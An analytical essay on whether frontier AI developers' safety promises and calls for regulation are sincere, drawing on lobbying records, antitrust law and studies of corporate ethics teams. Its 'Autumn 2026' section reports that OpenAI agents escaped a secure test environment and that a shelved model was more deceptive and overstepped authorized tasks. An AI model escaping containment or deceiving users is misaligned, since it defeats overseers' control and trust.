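The companies have mostly delivered measures that let them keep releasing models. Filters against dangerous requests, for example, make a release easier to defend. By April 2026, Anthropic had also launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report, meeting two of the goals it set in February. Neither goal required it to hold back a model, whereas the promises it withdrew were more likely to cause a long delay. The main exception is OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which followed a serious incident.

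### Companies that promised little

In general, companies that promised more have better safety records. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed frameworks early, and they lead the Future of Life Institute's index. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, received a failing grade. If reverse coupling outweighed every other difference between companies, we would expect the opposite ranking.

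That doesn't show that promises improve conduct. The invented developers above produced a similar pattern when promises had no effect or even did harm. Some of the index's grades also give companies credit for publishing policies, so a company that promises more can score better without doing anything else.

Signing a commitment is not enough to ensure that a company acts on it. Mistral and xAI signed the Seoul commitments and failed along with DeepSeek, while Apple signed the White House commitments and met only four of the 30 indicators. A count of broken promises would also unfairly favour companies that made none, because companies with detailed promises have more to withdraw. For example, the four companies criticized for weakening their pause commitments would have avoided that criticism if they had never made them.

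A company's promises may also affect other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the idea helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic's promise did change its rivals' behavior, comparing the companies would understate the promise's effect.

The laws could support either side of the dispute. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but largely let developers decide what the frameworks contain. An aspirational reading is that voluntary talk became a legal duty. A reading closer to reverse coupling is that lawmakers left the substance to the companies because of the voluntary frameworks, and might otherwise have set stricter rules. Gallagher thinks lawmakers could not have passed anything that ignored the industry's existing approach.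 If that is right, the likely alternative was no law at all, which favours the aspirational reading.

But a company has a reason to promise less once its promises become legally binding. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with the California law, and left its more detailed policy voluntary.

### What would settle the question

AI companies have carried out some costly safety measures after promising them. But even a clear public promise can be withdrawn before it is needed. Anthropic promised to pause, then withdrew the promise before any model had required a pause. We can't tell from this evidence whether the promises caused the safety measures, or whether the companies would have been more cautious if they had promised nothing.

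Researchers cannot compare large numbers of companies, as Westphal and Zajac did, because there are few frontier developers and nearly all the leading ones have made safety promises. They could partly get around this by comparing safety measures instead of companies. For each developer, they would list the measures experts were recommending at a given date, note which ones it had promised, and record when it put each one into use. Comparing promised and unpromised measures within the same company would control for differences between companies in wealth and general attitude.

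The companies would still have chosen what to promise, so researchers would need budgets and plans from before each promise to check whether a company had already decided to take the measure. They could also look for promises that a company made for reasons unrelated to its plans. For example, a summit host might ask every company to sign a standard list that includes measures some of them had never considered.

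If reverse coupling is right, lawmakers, reporters and employees should also ask about a measure less often after a company commits to it. Researchers could count their questions and demands in the months before and after the promise, and compare them with those about similar measures that nobody had promised. If the questions increased and the company then acted, that would support the aspirational view. If they dropped off and the company never adopted the measure, Brunsson's explanation would be much more plausible.

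## Do developers act as if they want the rules they ask for?

A developer may promise to slow down once the law slows everyone. If it believes that the race is dangerous and that only binding rules can end it, it should work to get those rules passed, and it should usually prefer an imperfect law to none. Its lobbying is therefore a better test of this defence than another warning would be.

A company's request for a strict law is weak evidence that it wants one if it doesn't expect the law to pass, because asking carries little risk. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members of the newly elected US Congress want heavy AI regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers lighter rules. Amodei recognizes that political institutions are slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them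 to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A company's support for or opposition to a bill that is close to passing is better evidence, because it could change the result.

### Laws that were close to passing

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. But in a 2022 paper for officials working on the EU's AI Act, OpenAI had argued against treating general-purpose systems as high risk in themselves, on the grounds that the danger depended on how people used them. Time magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission. OpenAI may have changed its mind in between. But about a week after testifying, Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days.

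The EU published a voluntary code in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, although Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test of developers' support for regulation because it would have imposed real costs on them. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the models most expensive to train to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California.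 Google and Meta opposed it too. Meta's main concern was that developers who release their models openly would be liable for what other people did with them.

Anthropic first asked for amendments to California's SB 1047, including one to stop the state from penalizing a developer before any harm had occurred. After Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered his own company. Newsom vetoed it.

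The next bill, SB 53, mainly required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote in 2025. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal testing agreement instead of separate state requirements. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, worried that an early version of New York's RAISE Act was too broad. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the amended law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, while asking for federal legislation.

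In April 2026, OpenAI publicly backed an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over large-scale harm, including deaths, and Anthropic publicly opposed it, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026). Seeking protection from lawsuits is hard to reconcile with wanting binding rules.

### One federal rule instead of fifty

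When OpenAI opposes state bills, it usually argues that Congress should act instead. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, both OpenAI and Google asked for federal policy to override state laws on frontier AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the industry wants this so that companies can follow a single guideline instead of a different one in each state. That is reasonable, because fifty sets of tests could take up a safety team's time without making anyone safer.

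But the argument supports removing state laws only once a federal law replaces them. In 2025, Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years without setting a federal standard in its place. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A federal law could also leave some state laws in place. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from June 2026, would keep several recent measures in New York, California and Illinois, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

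*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained of a long history of tech companies "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Federal lobbying filings can't show whether he is right, because they give the amount spent and the subjects discussed but not which side the company took. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, and either sum could have paid for support or opposition.

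Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, campaigns for light national rules and against candidates who favor strict state ones. Its first target was Bores. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of its main donors. Meta set up its own funds to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

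Brockman gave his own money, so under OpenAI's procedures the donation does not count as the company's. But he also signed OpenAI's November 2026 memo calling for shared limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He could reconcile the two by saying he wants strict national rules and no state ones, but that would be convincing only if he supported candidates who would vote for the national rules.

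Of these companies, Anthropic comes closest to doing what the conditional defence requires, though it asked for changes that weakened SB 1047 and its eventual support for the bill was lukewarm. OpenAI's record up to the spring of 2026 fits the defence poorly, because the company asked for regulation in general but resisted several of the laws actually proposed. Meta has also lobbied against strict rules, but this is consistent with its public position, since Zuckerberg openly opposes a coordinated slowdown.

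### Autumn 2026 in order

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the company's blog that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Cheng summarizes the three steps Amodei proposed in his September 12 essay: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right".

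A week later, OpenAI had to stop some of its work. Its agents had escaped a secure test environment for a second time, according to a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. On September 21, during the pause, the company called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

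Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

The table ends on November 30, when three companies made new appeals within hours of one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the appeals in *AI leaders beg* on December 2. The last column is an inference from what each constituency wants.

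| Date | Developer | What it did | Type | Whose demand it mainly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Astra | Action | Customers, investors |
| September 6 | OpenAI | Published Pachocki's warning about full-speed scaling | Talk | Staff, safety advocates |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Amodei asked all leading companies to slow down | Talk | Safety advocates, staff |
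| September 12 | OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind | Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the idea | Talk | Safety advocates, rivals |
| September 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Promised outside evaluators employee-like access | Decision | Safety advocates, governments |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Action | Governments, staff |
| September 21 | OpenAI | Called for US-led international standards | Talk | Governments |
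| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision, carried out | Safety advocates, customers |
| September 29 | Leading developers | Signed a voluntary accord at the White House | Decision | Governments |
| October 28 | Google DeepMind | Opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users | Action | Customers, investors |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 | Action | Customers, investors |
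| November 17 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Action | Customers, investors |
| November 18 | Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 4 Neon | Action | Customers, investors |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Amodei proposed detailed legislation | Talk | Safety advocates, staff |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by six weeks | Action | Staff, safety advocates |
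| November 30 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Called for shared limits; endorsed a global pact on human control | Talk | Safety advocates, governments |

Much of this is what Brunsson would predict, since developers directed their appeals to people worried about AI while releasing new models to customers. Google is the clearest example. Hassabis supported the slowdown in September, and Gemini 4 Neon was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The only act of restraint listed for Google in the table is signing a voluntary accord.

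Progress in publicly released models did not slow down. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a little over two months after Astra's release. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen by less than three points in that time. Two scores are weak evidence of the rate of progress, and the November models were probably well into development by September. Still, the September statements did not bring fewer or weaker models by the end of the year.

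### The steps that cost something

That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic reported three steps that each delayed a valuable model. We would expect the companies to avoid such steps if their warnings were only talk.

OpenAI's pause is the most visible example. Stopping its most capable models for eleven days was expensive, but a company whose agents have just escaped needs to find out how they did it, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. OpenAI's later changes are more telling. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. These measures add cost and inconvenience to every later training run, long after the embarrassment of the escape has passed.

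OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it did so before the model could harm the public. But the decision is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. Safety and sales were both reasons to shelve it, and Brunsson's theory predicts that a company's words and actions will match in such cases. OpenAI also had a replacement on the market seven weeks after the news broke.

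Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed pre-training its next one by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, so delaying it postpones everything that follows, and no customer was asking for that. VandeHei and Allen treat these delays as partial confirmation of reports that employees consider the strongest internal models unsafe to release. But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the delay and cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start on the original date.

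All three steps are evidence against the theory of empty talk, since each held back a valuable model. But they do not show that the companies slowed down because of the September appeal. OpenAI was responding to an escape and a failed test, and it would have had reason to do the same even if Amodei had never published anything.

Evaluator access, which both companies promised on September 12, could become a fourth costly step. Constantin says Anthropic's version gives evaluators the right to publish their findings. A company that expected to hide bad results would be foolish to grant that right. But Sacks questioned the independence of METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, so he at least would not take a favorable report as proof.

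### "Agree not to build it"

Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on the night of September 12. He wrote that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, the simplest course was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue the maker of a harmful product.

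Other leading Republicans gave much the same answer that weekend. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Trump said whoever wins AI wins. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a "kill switch" but would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

Sacks has a point. A few companies train the strongest models, and if they all stopped, progress at the frontier would pause for a while. They can postpone a training run without a law requiring it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both showed that autumn. If the danger is as grave as they say, it is odd to make the remedy depend on a Congress that everyone expects to be slow.

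Developers answer that a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join it, and only until one of them leaves. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote in November. Meta had already rejected the idea, and Chinese companies had not been asked. A company that followed Sacks's advice could also expect another administration official to accuse it of handing the lead to China. Four days before Sacks told the companies to go ahead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Curi and colleagues.

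OpenAI took up part of the dare. Two days after the essay, Altman said the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 29 the leading developers signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves, which was close to what Johnson and Hassett had asked for. By December, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Brunsson would worry that the accord made a law less urgent, and the developers gave the administration a reason to say the matter was under control.

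### Whether the rules would protect the companies that ask for them

Sacks's other charge is regulatory capture. In November he objected that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones can't, especially companies that make many small custom models. In October he had criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating on Capitol Hill. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

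That is a serious objection to a fixed threshold, because computing power gets cheaper and a limit that catches only a handful of companies now may catch hundreds later. Lawmakers could easily fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California did for the stricter duties in SB 53. A company would resist such changes if it wanted to burden its small rivals, but would have little reason to if it wanted to control the most dangerous models. Safety advocates do have a reason to cover some smaller models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

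Sacks had accused Anthropic in July of trying to restrict open-source competition. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that calling Chinese open models products of intellectual property theft would scare off the American start-ups that build on them. This charge is more plausible than the one about fixed costs, because free models take customers directly from Anthropic, and a dispute about theft has little to do with slowing frontier AI development.

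Amodei replies that he founded Anthropic to reduce the risk from the whole industry's models, not just its own (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Founders often say such things, and his statement can't settle a dispute about motive. His proposals are better evidence. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can help develop the next one.

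Audits and paperwork fit the capture theory well, since they cost a small company proportionally more. The waiting period doesn't fit it well, because it would most burden companies whose models are good enough to speed up AI research, including Anthropic, and wouldn't burden a start-up with an ordinary model. Government power to block a release would also mainly affect the leading companies. A company designing rules to hurt its rivals would probably leave out both the waiting period and the power to block releases.

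Terry adds that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of what it proposes. The conditional defence does not require it to adopt the rest alone. But Anthropic could wait a short time before using a new model for research, and it has shown that it can survive a six-week delay. If it observed the full wait without a law, it would be hard to accuse the company of asking only for rules it never expected to follow.

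A rule can make the public safer and also protect the company that proposed it, and an executive may want it for both reasons. So even if the companies are guilty of regulatory capture, they may still be sincere about the danger.

### Would an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Sacks told the companies to agree among themselves but not to ask for an antitrust waiver. Agreeing without a waiver is risky because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow down by itself without breaking that law, but an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate it.

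Six days after Sacks's reply, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that they want triple damages and an order to stop it. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

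It is uncertain whether that would succeed in court. Executives who say in public that everyone should slow down have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the run of releases in November weakens any claim that they carried out a pact to slow down. An explicit agreement with fixed limits would be easier to challenge. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking for a justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

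Safety may not count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. Developers who said that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that a narrow safety standard makes their products better and so helps competition, but that is harder to show for a general agreement to improve products more slowly.

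The antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. Several thought the rule of reason could already handle genuine safety cooperation. One said that, under the engineers' case, agencies arguably may not trade competition for safety at all. Another warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name its respondents, so the survey gives examples of informed opinion but doesn't show how common each view is among experts.

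Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a planned agreement. Just Security notes that these procedures often take months. A favorable opinion would not stop consumers from suing. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

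In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrower exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defensive measures against national security risks, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). PolicyRisk explains that a company sued over such cooperation would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security, and that the bill would not protect price-fixing or dividing up a market. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

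Google endorsed the Schiff and Banks bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. This is little evidence of whether Google wants binding rules, because the bill permits cooperation without requiring it. The bill also would not clearly cover an agreement to train models more slowly, since such an agreement is neither threat information nor a defence against an adversary.

The request for an antitrust waiver has made officials more suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time. Amodei had described a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would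 let them coordinate a slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Ferguson's suspicion goes too far, because a developer can consistently want both a law and an exemption that lets it cooperate with other developers until the law passes. But a law would let the government punish a developer that went too fast, while an exemption alone would let the companies set their own limits and drop them when they liked. A developer that works much harder for the exemption than for the law is therefore asking more for freedom to coordinate than for rules.

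Antitrust law is therefore a good reason not to sign a private pact, but it excuses little else. Companies may lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint petitions to government. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs in California say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If Congress then ordered every developer to slow down, obeying would not be a conspiracy.

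### Telling a sincere request from a substitute

Sincere and insincere companies can say the same things about regulation while a law is far off, but they should act differently as it gets closer. A developer that wants to be bound has more reason to spend money and political favors when a bill might pass, and should accept some provisions it dislikes. A developer that asks for rules as a substitute for restraint would see the same bill as a threat. We would expect it to start objecting to the wording, or to say that another legislature should act instead.

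OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 looks like the second pattern, since the company had asked for federal licensing the year before and then cited federal responsibility as a reason to reject a state bill. One case doesn't establish the pattern, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. A company that objects to every available bill is harder to believe, and it should at least be able to name or draft one it would accept.

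Anthropic's conduct was closer to the first pattern, because it became more supportive of both California bills as they neared a vote. Its amendments to SB 1047 can be read as making the bill more workable or as preventing the state from acting until it was too late. One way to judge an amendment is to ask whose obligations it reduces. Raising a threshold to exempt start-ups doesn't directly benefit a large developer that proposes it, whereas removing penalties for the largest developers does.

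The most revealing bill would burden the company asking for it more than its competitors, for example by imposing a waiting period only on whoever had the strongest model. Regulatory capture could not explain a company's support for such a bill, and cheap talk could not explain spending a large sum to pass it. The new Congress may offer a chance to see how developers act. If a member introduces Amodei's proposals in January, the developers' trade associations and the political funds that their executives finance will have to support the bill, oppose it or take no position.

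## Is the gap intended, and by whom?

When an AI developer asks for regulation and then opposes a bill, its chief executive may never have wanted regulation, or its lobbyists may have opposed the bill without checking what the chief executive had said. Outsiders would see the same conduct either way. On most accounts, whether this is moral hypocrisy depends on what the company's decision-makers knew, intended or failed to ask, so we need evidence about how such gaps arise inside companies. That evidence comes mainly from interviews with managers and staff and, since the spring of 2026, from sworn testimony about OpenAI.

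### Faking it and muddling through

Crilly and colleagues studied why companies under the same pressure respond differently. They chose 17 multinationals in seven industries and matched them into groups of two or three by industry, size and geographic reach. All 17 had adopted policies on social responsibility, but in each group at least one company carried them out much better than another. From late 2005 to early 2007, the researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives. They checked the interviews against company documents and the scores of three rating agencies.

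They then gave each company a score from 0 to 1 on four conditions:

- **How easily it could hide what it did.** The researchers compared outsiders' opinions of companies in each industry with the scores of an agency that had better data. Where outsiders were too generous, companies could hide more.
- **Whether outsiders agreed** on what companies in the industry owe society.
- **Whether the company's own managers agreed** on the same question.
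- **Why managers cared.** Executives divided ten points between reasons such as reducing the company's risks and finding new business.

This study used fuzzy-set analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with a result, whereas most statistical studies estimate the average effect of each condition. It found two combinations that regularly occurred with neglected policies.

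Three companies were "faking it". Outsiders could not easily see what they did. Their managers saw social responsibility mainly as protection against risk and disagreed about what it involved. In all three, the unit responsible for it was part of communications or corporate relations. An executive at one, a food and drink company, said it had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its behavior. Even so, some people at these companies were sincere. The compliance head of one, a mining company, wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously, but called such concerns "out of scope" there because only financial results counted.

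Another three companies were "muddling through". Outsiders wanted different things from them, and their managers disagreed too. Head offices wrote policies, then left much of the work to regions, business units or middle managers, who interpreted the policies differently or lacked the skills to apply them. One environmental campaigner who had visited a technology company's factories in China thought even its head office knew too little about conditions there.

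Some people in a company that is muddling through may still be acting deliberately. A regional head of another technology company withdrew from a project with an education ministry and justified the decision by citing a lack of local acceptance. Crilly and colleagues call such gaps emergent because the company's leaders did not intend them, although a local manager may have.

The evidence of intent is what people told interviewers, and each pattern is based on three companies. By the study's own measure, the two patterns together account for only 58% of the neglect in the sample. The method also shows which conditions occur together, but it doesn't establish that they cause anything.

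### What this predicts for AI developers

Both conditions in the study's title seem to hold for AI developers. Outsiders can see little of how a developer tests its models, and they disagree about what it should do. In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

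The study's closest match to an AI developer is a group of four banks and food companies, whose industries were hard to see into and whose outsiders disagreed with one another. The three companies that were muddling through came from the technology and chemical industries, which the researchers judged easy for outsiders to see into, so the study doesn't show that AI developers must be both faking it and muddling through.

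| Company | Did its managers agree on what it owed society? | Did they see business opportunities in it? | Did it carry out its policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighFinance (bank) | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Edible (food) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capital (bank) | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Consumption (food) | No | No | No |

Only Consumption was faking its commitment to responsible conduct. HighFinance carried out its policies because its managers shared a view of what the bank was for. Edible's managers disagreed about what their company was for, but they thought responsible conduct would win the trust of suppliers, communities and governments. Capital adopted its policies later than the others, and its ratings suggest that it improved afterwards.

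The study gives us no reason to presume that a developer is faking its safety work just because that work is hard to see and its critics disagree. It suggests looking at the managers, and we would expect deliberate evasion where they see a safety measure only as protection against trouble and cannot agree on it.

The same company may follow different patterns for different measures. Managers can easily see a business opportunity in filters that make a model acceptable to large customers, but they can hardly see one in a long pause. This fits the record of Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly delivered the measures that let them keep releasing models. Without an obvious business opportunity, a pause would depend on a shared conviction among managers, as at HighFinance.

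Four companies are too few to support a confident prediction, and technology companies are much harder to see into now than the researchers judged them to be in 2007. The findings still give critics a reason to be careful. If aggressive campaigns lead executives to think mainly about risk, companies may follow only the letter of a rule and spend their money on politics. Accusing a developer of insincerity could make its managers think more like those at Consumption.

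### The staff whose job was to close the gap

Technology companies were hiring people to put AI principles into practice well before the slowdown debate. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

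The ethics staff found most product teams friendly but could usually only advise them, so they relied on charm and persistence. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another studied who had the most influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to a meeting.

Launch dates were the main obstacle. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch and they had no time to make one. Companies also rewarded people for results they could count, such as revenue or monthly users, and avoided harm is hard to count. One intern had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone prove this. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Each reorganization broke up the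 personal relationships the work relied on.

Ethics staff bore much of the personal risk. A man called Dave in the study had started his company's AI ethics work, but left because he expected to discover a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several participants thought that the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Developers also fear retaliation. In a June 2024 open letter, a group that included former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, as The Verge reported in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

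*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) drew on interviews with 26 people at eight companies in 2023 and found a somewhat more organized profession. Some companies required an ethics review before each release, and staff had built fairness measurements into engineers' everyday tools. But staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix could conflict with a product team's goals. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was brought in three months before a major launch and remembered the instruction as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

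Ethics staff could get product teams to make changes if they could point to a likely regulation, a defect in the product or a public crisis. Other problems rarely became a priority. Several participants accepted this arrangement and thought product managers should make the final decision. The ethics teams were also fragile, and companies laid off several participants before or after the interviews.

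### Managers who thought someone else was responsible

Ethics staff and engineers generally believed that product managers had the power to stop a launch. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers about this in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 of them, mostly at technology companies, and surveying 303 people in product management and related jobs.

The managers saw their job as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, not as gatekeeping, and many could not say what the standards were. In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 37% said they lacked incentives for it. Some assumed another team had dealt with the matter. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Another said promotions depended on shipping products.

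About 80% of respondents had taken at least one precaution, usually an easy one that an individual could take alone. 47% had considered and protected data privacy, but only 14% had attacked a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The odds that a respondent had taken a given precaution were roughly two to four times as high where leaders were committed to responsible AI. The odds of attack testing were about 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. But a company that cares about safety may have committed leaders, a written policy and more testing, so these numbers don't show what a new policy would achieve.

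Across the interviews, ethics staff wait for product managers, who wait for senior leaders or assume that the ethics staff have already approved the product. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. A company can neglect its principles in this way without anyone deciding to, which is close to what Fairfax calls siloed hypocrisy.

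Senior leaders are harder to excuse, because they set the launch dates, choose what to reward and decide whether a safety team can stop a product. A chief executive who announces principles but promotes people only for shipping products should be able to guess that employees will put shipping first. An executive who did guess this, and expected the public to believe otherwise, was only pretending to be committed to the principles.

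These studies mostly cover fairness, privacy and similar concerns at ordinary technology companies. About a fifth of the survey's respondents worked in information technology, and many of the product managers only used AI models made by others. Frontier developers have larger safety teams and formal release reviews, and their leaders often talk about safety, so a senior manager at one of them is less likely to be unaware of the safety team.

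### What leaders of frontier developers knew in 2026

The employee statement on tools for slowing AI development, published on July 28, 2026, was closer to an agreed position than to the revolt by worried staff it is sometimes called. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that the signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, research chief and head of safety. Meta's chief scientist and two senior figures at Google DeepMind also signed.

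The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says competitive pressure discourages each company from slowing down alone. It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

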